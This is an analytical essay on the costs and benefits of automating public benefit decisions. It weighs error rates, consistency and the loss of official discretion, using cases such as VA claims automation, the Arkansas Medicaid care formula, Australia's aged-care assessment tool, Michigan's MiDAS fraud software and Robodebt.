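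In the most direct test of the tool, which is now old, VA's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) checked 60 claims for high blood pressure (*Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project*, 2023). The tool's summary sheets were deficient for 37% of the first 30 claims and 57% of the next 30. As a result, officials made wrong decisions on more than a quarter of the 60 claims. The sample was small and covered only one condition, and VA has since changed the software to the inspector general's satisfaction. VA OIG later found that, in the separate system for survivors' death claims, VA checked automated claims less rigorously than traditional ones.

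People who work with the current tool still report mistakes. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans' claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), an investigation from the Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, reported in November that VA employees said the tool's mistakes could lead to benefits being delayed or denied. Jason Anderson, a rater who left in May 2025, told The War Horse that the tool let him process more claims but was "really hit or miss", and that he often had to find what it had missed. Debus said some clients got letters wrongly telling them they had used the wrong form.

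Such accounts are good evidence that the tool makes mistakes, and of what kind, but a poor guide to how often, because lawyers mostly meet veterans whose claims have gone wrong. It can also be hard to tell whether the tool or a person made the mistake. Katz describes a veteran whose refusal letter discussed medical problems he did not have, which he put down to someone copying text from another veteran's letter. Officials could make that mistake before VA had AI. An accuracy rate of 94% can be progress for VA and still leave many errors for lawyers to see, so neither side's evidence refutes the other's. To find out whether the tool helps, VA would have to publish error rates for similar claims decided with and without it.

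### How much depends on the official

Consistency is easiest to measure where an office assigns similar cases to different officials more or less at random. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) measured it for US asylum decisions and found that Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another. If those two judges had heard the same 100 applicants, they would have disagreed about at least 83 of them.

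Differences between places can be just as large. In 2008 GAO reported that applicants in San Francisco's immigration court were 12 times as likely to receive asylum as those in Atlanta, even after adjusting for nationality, legal representation and other factors. The comparison covers only applicants who had first applied to an asylum officer, and GAO could not adjust for the strength of each person's story.

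Research described by Medical Xpress (2019) also found inconsistent judgments in similar cases at the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The board had tried to improve quality by having an elite group of lawyers check a random 5% of its cases before it issued decisions. The checked cases were appealed, and sent back for further work, about as often as the unchecked ones. So an agency can't safely assume that adding another layer of review will be enough to fix its officials' errors.

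Comparing officials' approval rates can overstate or understate noise. An official who specialises in difficult cases may be correct to approve few of them. Two officials who each approve half of their applicants may look consistent, even if they would decide every case differently when given the same files. The better test is to give several officials the same files and count how often they disagree.

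A rule-based system will pass that test perfectly, since it gives the same answer whenever it receives the same data. But it may still treat like cases differently. Two veterans with the same hearing loss may see different examiners, and one may have a lost service record, so the system receives different data about them and may decide their claims differently. A language model's answer can also change with the wording of a claim, or between runs on the same file, so an agency should test it on both reworded and repeated files.

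### Adding up bias and noise

The formula for average squared error comes from splitting each error into the systematic error, or bias, which is the average over all cases, and a remainder particular to the case:

error = bias + remainder

Squaring this gives bias² + 2 × bias × remainder + remainder². The remainders average zero, so the middle term disappears when the agency averages over all cases, leaving:

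mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here, noise is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

Suppose officials set a weekly benefit with no bias and noise of $10, while a system pays everyone exactly $6 too little. The officials' mean squared error is 0² + 10² = 100, and the system's is 6² + 0² = 36. By this measure the system is much better, even though all its errors are underpayments, and it would stay better as long as its bias was below $10.

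Across 10,000 claimants, the system withholds $60,000 a week. The officials' errors, if independent, mostly cancel out and typically leave the total within about a thousand dollars of the right amount. The officials' errors are also easier to notice. Two neighbours with the same injury who compare payments may see that an official has treated them differently, but under the system their payments match, so neither has a reason to suspect an error.

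On the other hand, bias is much easier to correct once someone has found it. Adding $6 to every payment would remove the system's error completely, but no single adjustment would remove noise. To reduce noise, the agency could average three officials' independent assessments of each claim. This would cut the score from 100 to about 33, slightly better than the system's, but would triple the staff cost. The agency could also give officials software that flags likely mistakes in their drafts, as the US Social Security Administration does. The case for the system is therefore strongest where the agency can reliably detect the system's bias.

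Consistency has some value of its own, since people can plan around a predictable rule and resent getting less than a neighbour with the same claim. It is worth most when the rule is right. VA still decides some claims on outdated medical criteria, and a system that applied them flawlessly would repeat the mistake for every veteran they affect. Officials who depart from a bad rule may decide some of those cases correctly, though other officials may do worse than the rule.

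If experienced officials split evenly over whether a type of evidence is enough, the law may be unclear. The agency should then settle the question openly before anyone builds one of the answers into software.

### Use of information

The best-known estimate of the potential gains from using information better comes from the bail research that Coglianese and Lai cite. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial. State law at the time required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would not return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used records of about 750,000 defendants from 2008 to 2013 to train and test a model that predicts missed court dates from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. They tested it on cases it had not seen.

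The judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those they released failed to appear. The researchers estimated that the model could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear. The paper often calls failure to appear "crime" for short, so readers can easily mistake the main result for one about new offences. The researchers also found gains when they measured new offences.

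The missing outcomes for jailed defendants create what researchers call the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge releases the 60 whose relatives came to court to support them and jails the other 40. Six of the 60, or 10%, miss their court date. A model trained on those 60, without data on the relatives, would predict 10 missed dates if all 100 were released. If 12 of the 40 in jail would also have missed theirs, the true number is 18, and the model has underestimated the risk of releasing everyone.

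Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing lenient and strict judges who heard similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers can have the model choose 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Because the lenient judge released all 90, they know how the remaining 80 behaved and can compare that group fairly with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the model's group missed court, the model chose better than the strict judge.

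This method can only test a policy stricter than the lenient judge's, because it never releases anyone whom that judge jailed. The headline estimates also rely on missing outcomes filled in from released defendants with similar records. The evidence that judges misjudge the riskiest defendants is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact figure of 41.9%.

The estimate also assumes that somebody follows the model's advice. Kentucky required its judges to consider a risk assessment from 2011. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Failures to appear and new offences both rose. Kentucky used a simpler tool, so its experience does not refute the New York estimates, but an agency should not budget for a gain that has only been simulated.

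Benefit offices have selective labels too. A fraud model learns mainly from claims that somebody chose to investigate, and fraudulent claims that nobody suspected go into its training data as honest. Debus suggested judging VA by how many appeals succeed, but that measure would miss most wrongful grants.

The bail model used a short list of facts, whereas a language model can read the whole file. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experimenters had varied whether the lower court's ruling fitted precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), by the same authors, tested GPT-5 on a car-accident case from a study of 61 federal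 judges. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

These results are strong evidence that language models can apply law to facts, but weaker evidence of how much a benefits office would gain. The experimenters supplied all the relevant material, while a claims processor may have to notice that a hospital record is missing. Some of the judges may also have bent the law deliberately to reach a result they thought fair, so the other 48% were not necessarily mistakes.

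Since August 2025, VA has run a pilot closer to its daily work, in which a program fills in medical questionnaires from veterans' existing records. This can spare veterans an examination. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told Congress that the program had completed more than 1,000 cases quickly and with high accuracy. The significance of that accuracy depends on what VA compared the answers with. A questionnaire can match the records and still leave out a symptom that no doctor wrote down, so VA would need to examine some of the same veterans in person to find such omissions.

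### What the public values

People may want other things from an agency more than faster and more accurate decisions. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States. Each considered one of four decisions: a health insurance premium, a job application, a prison sentence or a mortgage rate. Participants preferred human decision-makers in three of the four scenarios. They liked automation for its efficiency and apparent objectivity in structured tasks, but valued people's ability to understand context and consider things that data don't capture.

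The researchers also made participants choose between imperfect systems. In the hiring scenario, one system strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct, and another treated everyone alike but was highly inaccurate. Preferences varied with what was at stake, and many participants were willing to accept some bias, loss of privacy or risk of manipulation to get the outcome they wanted.

Only the prison sentence was a government decision, and the online survey's participants were not waiting five months for a disability payment. An agency should therefore ask its own claimants before deciding how much speed matters to them. It should also ask what they mean by accuracy. Participants tended to regard an unfair result as inaccurate, so a 94% accuracy rate may do little to reassure a veteran who believes that nobody considered her circumstances.

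## Estimating what is lost in flexibility and responsiveness

Considering someone's circumstances takes several separate abilities, and an agency that automates a decision may lose some of them and keep others.

### What an official can do that a fixed procedure cannot

Suppose a nurse visits an 82-year-old woman who has applied for help at home. One question on the form is whether she can dress herself, and she answers yes. But it is noon and she is still in her nightdress, so the nurse asks how long dressing takes. The woman says that on a bad day it takes an hour, and sometimes she gives up.

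The nurse has asked a question that was not on the form. She also sees that the form does not fit the case, because it offers only "yes" and "no" and the woman's arthritis comes and goes. She can count the bad days if the rules allow it, or refer the case to a supervisor if they do not. She might also bend the rules by ticking "no", which gets the woman some help but leaves a misleading record. She can also tell her superiors that the question does not work for anyone whose condition fluctuates, and they can rewrite it.

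A web form with the same two boxes does none of this. Its designers could add follow-up questions for the problems they foresee, and a telephone number would let some applicants reach a person. The loss of the report to superiors is the easiest to overlook, because the report mainly benefits future applicants, who don't know that anyone could have made it.

An agency can estimate part of the loss before it automates. It can take a sample of recent files, count how often officials departed from the usual outcome, and ask other experienced officials to judge those cases without seeing the original decision. Suppose officials departed from it in 40 of 1,000 cases, and the second group thinks that they were right in 30 and wrong in 10. If each good departure prevents $3,000 of harm and each bad one causes $2,000:

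value of discretion = (30 × $3,000) − (10 × $2,000) = $70,000

That comes to $70 per case. If only 15 of the 40 departures were right, the result would be −$5,000, so the agency would do slightly better without discretion. The estimate will usually be too low because it leaves out the reports to superiors and because files rarely record every question an official thought to ask.

### Cases that nobody foresaw

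In *Street-Level Algorithms* (2019), the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein compared automated systems with the front-line officials whom Lipsky described. Both have to apply a general policy to particular people and deal with cases that policymakers did not foresee. Alkhatib and Bernstein argued that the systems and the officials differ in when they can reconsider a category.

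Suppose a benefit is reserved for carers who live with the person they look after, and a man applies who has knocked a door through the wall between his flat and his mother's. An official can decide that the condition is meant to identify people who are on hand day and night, and conclude that he qualifies. She works out where the category's boundary lies while deciding his case. A system trained on past claims applies the boundary it has already learned and refuses him, perhaps because the two addresses differ. Its developers can move the boundary only if somebody notices the mistake and they retrain the system, and by then others like him may also have been refused.

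One of their examples was YouTube, whose software wrongly treated videos by transgender people about their own lives as unsuitable for advertisers. A moderator who considered the rule's purpose could have seen on first viewing that the videos were suitable.

The argument concerns what officials can do, and they don't always do it. An official with 60 files on her desk may refuse the man because his address is different, without thinking about the purpose of the rule.

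It also fits language models less well than it fits the systems of 2019. A language model can read the man's letter about the door, take the rule's purpose into account and reach the official's conclusion before it issues a decision. An agency can also set it up to send follow-up questions and refer any case that the rules don't seem to cover. So it is no longer true in general that a trained system can only apply its old boundary, though it is still true of risk scores and similar models.

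Some of the difference between an official and a model remains. An instruction to refer unusual cases works only if the model classifies them as unusual. The model also depends on what reaches the file, which won't include the nightdress unless someone mentions it or the model's questions happen to bring it up. And an official who settles the question of the door remembers her ruling and may tell her colleagues, whereas a language model usually starts each file afresh. Unless the agency stores earlier rulings and supplies them with new cases, the model may refuse the next applicant with the same door.

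Posner and Saran's experiments suggest that models may also be less likely than judges to depart from a rule when the facts are sympathetic. That is a drawback when lawmakers failed to consider those facts.

### Local knowledge and the power to object

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argued more broadly that a state can tax or help only the people it can find in its records, so it simplifies what it governs, for example by imposing fixed surnames and standard maps of land ownership. Scott called this making society legible. He argued that it becomes dangerous when officials treat the simplified record as complete and reshape society to match it.

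Scott's best-known example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters who measured woodland by its yield of timber replaced mixed forest with rows of a single species, often Norway spruce. The first generation of trees grew well, but the second did much worse because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and variety of species that kept the soil healthy, none of which appeared in their records. Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical, local knowledge that such schemes discard. In home care, it would include knowing that the daughter who "lives nearby" works nights.

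Scott's worst cases, such as the forced collectivisation of Soviet farms, also involved an authoritarian state and people too weak to resist it, so they don't show that a benefits formula in a democracy will end in disaster. Scott also accepted that legibility makes public health and welfare programmes possible. The forestry example is more useful as a warning about evaluation. An agency that judges a new system only by what is recorded on its form will miss harm caused by what the form leaves out, and the first results may look excellent.

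Scott's criticism applies less to machine learning, because it discards less detail. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, note that it can sort people into much narrower categories than a nineteenth-century office could, but they worry that people find these categories harder to contest. Someone who knows how an office has classified her can dispute the definition or join others in the same position, and officials sometimes change the category in response. She can't do this if she doesn't know the category exists, or if it doesn't match any group people would recognise.

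They illustrate this with American credit. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely relied on broad traits such as race, sex and neighbourhood. Anyone who looked at a map could see redlining, the practice of marking off poor and mainly Black districts as bad risks. Individual credit scores then gave each person a separate number, which made it harder for borrowers to act together. Later models drew on fainter signals, such as the average battery level of a borrower's phone. Racial disparities persisted but became harder to see.

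Most of Farrell and Fourcade's evidence comes from companies, and they concede that the old bureaucracies often ignored even loud complaints. Their argument applies best to scores learned from data. If a government publishes the rules of a benefits formula, people may find the formula easier to contest than an official's private impressions. But governments do not always publish these rules, and people may struggle to object even to a formula made of ordinary rules.

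### A formula for hours of care in Arkansas

Arkansas uses Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, to pay carers who help disabled people at home. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their judgement to set the weekly hours of care. The state then adopted a formula called Resource Utilization Groups. Nurses still went through a long questionnaire, but software used about 60 of the answers to place each person in one of 23 groups, and the group determined the hours.

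Colin Lecher described what followed in The Verge's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018). The formula cut the weekly care of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours to 32, although her condition had not improved. The nurse who assessed her could not explain why. Some people gained hours, but others, including people with cerebral palsy and quadriplegia, lost them. Several of those who lost hours told the courts that they had gone without food or had to lie in their own waste. An average across the programme would have hidden these losses, so an agency estimating the harm a formula does should look first at the people who lose most.

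Legal Aid of Arkansas sued, and the litigation exposed several errors. The software company had installed a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes-related problems. The program also mishandled cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds of people, mostly by reducing their hours. In another instance, an assessor had recorded that a man had no foot problems because his foot had been amputated.

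The errors in the software are the best evidence for giving nurses discretion. A nurse free to set the hours could have seen that 32 were too few for Dobbs without knowing anything about the code. The amputee's case is evidence against discretion, because a person applied the form so literally. Supporters of the formula also made the serious argument that nurses had given different hours to people with similar needs.

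In May 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the formula because the state had adopted it without properly notifying the public and inviting comments. The ruling did not establish that a nurse must make the final decision. In 2019 the state moved to a method that allots time to individual tasks such as bathing and dressing.

### Australia's assessors without an override

In Australia, the law prevents officials from departing from the result of the Integrated Assessment Tool, which the government introduced in July 2024 to help determine how much subsidised care older people receive. An assessor enters information on matters such as mobility, cognition and daily living. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* explains that the tool converts the answers into scores and uses them to place the person in one of eight funding classes. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority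 for care at home. The health department says the tool is a rule-based process and not AI, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site. The case is therefore poor evidence about language models, though it is evidence about fixed procedures in general.

Guidance issued in May 2025 told assessors that they could accept or adjust the tool's results. From 1 November 2025, when a new home-care programme began, they could adjust them only in a few predefined circumstances. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports how the department's Julia Atkinson described assessors' remaining role at a Senate hearing. Assessors decide to run the algorithm and confirm that the information in it accurately represents the person. They can also write free-text notes, which help them draw up a support plan, but the algorithm does not use these notes when it sets the funding.

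The assessor can still ask further questions, in an interview that may last three hours, and see when the form does not fit the case, but she can't act on it. Her superiors may not hear about the problem, since the department could not tell senators how often assessors had challenged a result.

The department argued in its defence that the old system had allowed too much discretion. People with similar needs had received very different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Nationally, 20 to 25% of packages were at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions up to 60% were. Differences in age and health could explain some of that gap, though probably not all of it. The department also pointed to $4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, because people may also leave money unspent when they can't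 find a carer.

The tool has had trouble with people whose health declines quickly. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that the government created a separate priority route for people with motor neurone disease in June 2026, after the tool repeatedly failed to recognise how urgent their cases were. The delay, of the kind Alkhatib and Bernstein described, lasted seven months. An assessor who could override the tool could have moved the first such patient up the queue on the day of the visit.

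The harm done by a wrong priority depends on how scarce care is. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) models a strict ranking in which everyone in the top category receives help before anyone in the next. Suppose there are three categories of 100 people each and 150 places. Everyone in the top category gets a place, as does half of the middle category, but nobody in the bottom one does. Wrongly moving someone from the top category to the middle lowers her chance of care from 100% to 50%. If the budget shrinks to 110 places, the same mistake lowers it to 10%. An agency can avoid this sharp drop between categories by giving each a fixed share of the places, but it then has to turn away some of the people in greatest need.

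Nobody has measured how often the Australian tool is wrong. Liao reports 989 requests for review between November 2025 and early June 2026, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25. Publicity may account for part of the rise. The department had finalised 606 of them, changing 132 decisions and upholding 92. In most of the rest, the applicant had withdrawn the request or had no legal standing. The department changed 59% of the decisions it either changed or upheld. That share is high, but people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case, and many frail people never ask. The figures also don't show whether the formula was at fault or an assessor had entered the wrong information.

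In July the aged care minister, Sam Rae, conceded that some people's circumstances "don't necessarily fit neatly into a framework" (SBS News, *'Damning admission'*, 2026). He announced that assessment organisations would be able to refer such cases to the system governor, the official in charge of the programme. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) summarises an October report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The report found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. It went further than the minister, recommending a law that would allow officials to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct.

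The department had cited 22,000 live trials in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 as evidence of the work behind the tool. The Ombudsman replied that these involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The override was part of an early trial in 2022, in which actors played the older people. A trial in which assessors can correct the result shows little about how the tool will perform when they can't, unless the researchers record every correction.

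### When discretion helps and when it harms

Discretion has other problems besides the uneven decisions the Australian department complained about. An official who can bend a rule for someone she pities can also enforce it against someone she dislikes. Officials can also use local knowledge to give people less help, as Dutch officials did when they gave a woman a smaller grant because she could sew.

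Experiments have found prejudice in such choices. In *Deciding to Discipline* (2009), Sanford Schram, Joe Soss and colleagues gave welfare case managers in Florida descriptions of imaginary clients who had broken a programme rule, and varied details such as the client's name. A record of an earlier penalty made the case managers more likely to punish a client with a typically Black name, but not one with a typically white name. Software that never receives the name can't treat clients differently because of it, although it may still use facts that correlate with race.

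Prejudice can also affect the help that officials give before any decision. For *What Do I Need to Vote?* (2015), Ariel White, Noah Nathan and Julie Faller emailed local election officials across the United States with questions about voting. The officials were less likely to answer senders with Latino names, and the answers they did send them were worse. Officials who can ask a helpful extra question, as the nurse can, may likewise ask it of some applicants and not others. An automated system can ask everyone the same follow-up question.

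Discretion is most likely to help applicants when it concerns facts that an official can observe and explain, such as how long it takes someone to dress. It is more dangerous when the official must judge whether someone is honest, cooperative or deserving. Discretion is also more likely to help if officials have time for each case, must write down their reasons, and know that someone compares their decisions across groups of applicants. Without those conditions, a fixed rule may protect applicants better, especially those whom officials tend to distrust.

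However, a rule protects people only if it is based on the right information. If an agency suspects its officials of prejudice but knows that its form leaves out serious needs, it could let them raise an award above the formula amount but not lower it. That would stop officials from using discretion to punish people, but they could still raise awards only for applicants they like.

Another argument for software is that an agency can change it quickly. If a court decides that fluctuating conditions count, an agency with 5,000 assessors has to rewrite its guidance and retrain them all, and some will keep applying the old rule for months. A programmer may be able to change the rule for every applicant in a day.

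This is true once the agency knows what is wrong and has the authority to fix it. Programming the fix is often the quickest part. The Australian government expects to open its review route for exceptional aged-care cases in January 2027, 14 months after assessors lost their power to override. The Ombudsman's fuller remedy would need new legislation.

Software can also fall behind the law. In an earlier investigation, the Ombudsman examined automatic decisions to cancel unemployed people's income support without considering their circumstances. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* reports that the Ombudsman found these cancellations unlawful. The system made 964 of them between April 2022 and July 2024, according to Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'* (2025). The Ombudsman subtitled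 its report "When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't". Officials might also have kept applying the old law, but at least some of them would probably have read about the change.

When thousands of applicants share a known problem, changing the software will usually help them sooner than retraining staff. But an official with the power to act can help a woman whose problem nobody has seen before that same afternoon, while a fixed system cannot help her until enough people like her have complained.

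An agency that has already removed the override can still find out what it has lost. It can ask assessors to record the result they would have chosen, without letting that change the award, and have independent clinicians review a random sample of the disagreements. If the clinicians mostly agree with the assessors, the agency has good reason to restore the override. If they mostly agree with the tool, the department's defence becomes much stronger. Either way, the agency would learn of cases that don't fit the form without waiting for applicants to complain.

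## How one error spreads through an automated system and stays unnoticed

A nurse who misjudges one applicant's needs harms that applicant. A fault in a formula can harm everyone the formula covers, for as long as the agency keeps using it. A rough way to estimate the total is:

harm = decisions per year × error rate × years until noticed × cost of each error

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and its officials get 5% of them wrong. Over three years, they make 15,000 wrong decisions. An automated system that normally gets 2% wrong would make 6,000. But if a defect raises its error rate to 20% and nobody notices for three years, the system would make 60,000, four times as many as the officials.

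The comparison depends heavily on how soon the agency finds the defect. If it finds and fixes the defect after *t* years, and the system then returns to its usual 2%, the number of errors over the three years is:

20,000*t* + 2,000(3 − *t*) = 6,000 + 18,000*t*

This reaches the officials' 15,000 when *t* is half a year, so an agency that can reliably fix such a defect within six months is no worse off with the system.

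The likelihood of the defect also matters. If its probability is *p*, and it would go unnoticed for all three years, the expected number of errors is 6,000 + 54,000*p*, which is below 15,000 as long as *p* is less than one in six. Even if *p* were somewhat lower than that, a cautious agency might still prefer its officials, because 60,000 wrong decisions of the same kind could overwhelm the staff who handle appeals and refunds.

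The formula uses a fixed cost for each error, but a wrong debt usually does more damage the longer it stands. Suppose it costs the victim $1,000 at once and another $500 for every year until the agency cancels it. If the agency finds the defect after one year, the 20,000 errors have stood for six months on average and have cost victims $25 million. If it finds the defect after three years, the 60,000 errors have stood for 18 months on average and have cost $105 million, more than four times as much.

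Officials can share an error too, for example if their manual misstates the law. But some of them will probably remember the older rule or ask a lawyer, so the error is less likely to reach everyone.

Finally, the formula works only if an error ends once someone notices it. In Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands, people inside or close to the responsible agency noticed the error long before the agency stopped making it. In such cases, the formula should use the number of years until the agency corrects the error.

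### Michigan's fraud software

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to handle unemployment benefits. The system cost $47 million, and a state document described it as designed to run without human intervention, according to *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) by FOX 17, a local television station.

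A federal appeals court later described how part of MiDAS looked for fraud by comparing what claimants and employers had reported. When the records conflicted, the program sent the claimant a set of multiple-choice questions, and anyone who did not answer within ten days could automatically receive a finding of fraud. The program also spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so someone who worked for the first six weeks and claimed benefits for the next six could appear to be hiding wages. State law set the penalty at up to four times the disputed amount, plus interest.

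Fraud requires intent, and neither a mismatch in the records nor an unanswered message is good evidence of it. The claimant might have moved house or stopped checking an online account after finding a job.

The first warnings came from appeals. Judges upheld the finding of fraud in only 8% of them, according to OPEN MINDS's *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). The other 92% could overstate the error rate across all findings, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. But the Associated Press (2017) reported that a review of fraud cases found a 93% error rate where the computer had made the determination, so the rate seen in appeals was fairly accurate in this instance.

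The agency was a party to those appeals and received the rulings, but each ruling cancelled only one claimant's penalty and did not change the program. There were also fewer appeals than there should have been. The state auditor found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. It is unclear when the agency's senior managers first recognised the pattern.

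Outside pressure grew in 2015, when claimants sued in federal court and FOX 17 broadcast a series of reports about people wrongly accused. That autumn the agency said employees would start double-checking the program's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). By then the program had been making findings for about two years.

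In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency was reviewing about 28,000 old cases and had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed that year. By August the agency had finished reviewing about 62,800 fraud findings and had reversed roughly 44,000. It reversed 85% of those the computer made alone and 44% of those in which staff had taken some part. Refunds came to about $21 million. In 2022 Michigan's supreme court ruled that victims could also seek damages from the state, which then agreed to pay $20 million to settle the case.

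Of the findings made with some human involvement, 44% were still wrong, which matters when deciding how much to blame the software. These findings were much more accurate than those made without human involvement, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. Managers had chosen to treat silence as evidence of guilt, and legislators had set penalties that could turn a small mistake into a ruinous debt. The software applied those choices to tens of thousands of people without anyone looking at their files. Appeal judges found the error one case at a time, but the agency failed for two years to correct its cause.

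MiDAS also made mistakes in claimants' favor. A later audit found that the agency had set fraud penalties too low at least 49.4% of the time over 20 months and might have missed $840 million, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site. The auditors said that the agency had programmed its fraud software incorrectly. People have no reason to appeal a penalty that is too low, so the fault went unnoticed until the audit.

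### Robodebt

Australia pays many benefits fortnightly, and the amount depends on what the person earned in that fortnight. From 2015, the government looked for overpayments by dividing the income that employers had reported to the tax office evenly across the reported period of employment. Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* how this income averaging could produce debts that people did not owe.

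Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits. If her employer's record covered the whole year, the system divided A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and treated her as having earned A$1,000 in each, including those when she was out of work. It concluded that she had been overpaid. If she did not reply, or the department found her explanation unsatisfactory, it demanded repayment and added a 10% "recovery fee".

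Before Robodebt, the department also compared its records with the tax office's, but compliance officers picked the cases that looked most like overpayments and often asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt they stopped doing so, and the recipient had to prove the figure wrong.

The first warning came before the scheme started. In December 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation. The Department of Human Services made the payments and had proposed the scheme. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of those differences may have been small, but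 a method so rarely accurate is a poor basis for demanding money.

Both departments therefore knew of the legal problem, and officials advised the social services minister in a February 2015 brief that the plan needed new legislation. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March did not mention averaging and said that the way the government assessed income would not change. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that the proposal was likely to mislead ministers who did not know the background. It blamed a drive for savings and a culture in which officials were reluctant to deliver bad news.

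More warnings followed once the scheme was running:

- In a pilot in mid-2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than the budget had assumed. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department but did not send it.
- A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told her superiors in early 2016 that the process missed information needed to calculate a debt. She wrote to the head of the department in January 2017.
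- The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in early 2017. The Department of Social Services at first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then gave a false account of how officials had dealt with it. The Ombudsman's report relied on the department's assurance that the scheme was lawful, and the government quoted the report in its defence.
- In August 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice on whether averaging was lawful. The department paid for the advice but never had it finalised, and a year later the scheme was still raising debts.

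The government also used a misleading number in its public defence. It said that about 80% of the first letters sent in late 2016 had led to a debt, and critics called the other 20% an error rate. Neither figure measured accuracy, because the 80% included false debts produced by averaging, and someone in the 20% might have just received a query and answered it.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, should have been able to settle the matter. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 it made 431 decisions that questioned the use of averaging as evidence of a debt and about 114 that accepted it, so the department lost the argument in roughly four out of five of these cases. In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that the method was unlawful, and the department's lawyers found no grounds for an appeal.

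If the department had appealed and lost, it would have had to stop using averaging. It could avoid that risk by accepting each defeat, and keep using the method on everyone else. The Department of Social Services began an appeal against one ruling in 2018 but dropped it after a lawyer warned that it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients, and often other tribunal members, did not know about them.

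Court cases ended this. Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, sued in the Federal Court in 2019. The department recalculated Masterton's debt within days, and the government tried in both cases to avoid a ruling on averaging. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, gave an opinion that left it without an arguable defence. The minister responsible did not hear of it for another five weeks. On 19 November the government stopped raising debts solely by averaging, and later that month, with the government's consent, the court declared Amato's debt unlawful. The scheme closed in June 2020.

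Stopping the online scheme when it was publicly criticised in early 2017 would have spared most of the people it targeted. Figures in the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission show about 220,000 reviews in the scheme's first phase, before 2017, and about 929,000 in the later phases, so about 81% of the reviews came after the criticism. Many of these later reviews did not produce a debt, however, and averaging was used in only about half to two-thirds of the debts in the later years.

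Repaying and compensating the victims took longer than the scheme had lasted. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The government agreed to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts. A first class-action settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That settlement did not take account of evidence the Royal Commission later uncovered, so the victims' lawyers appealed, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

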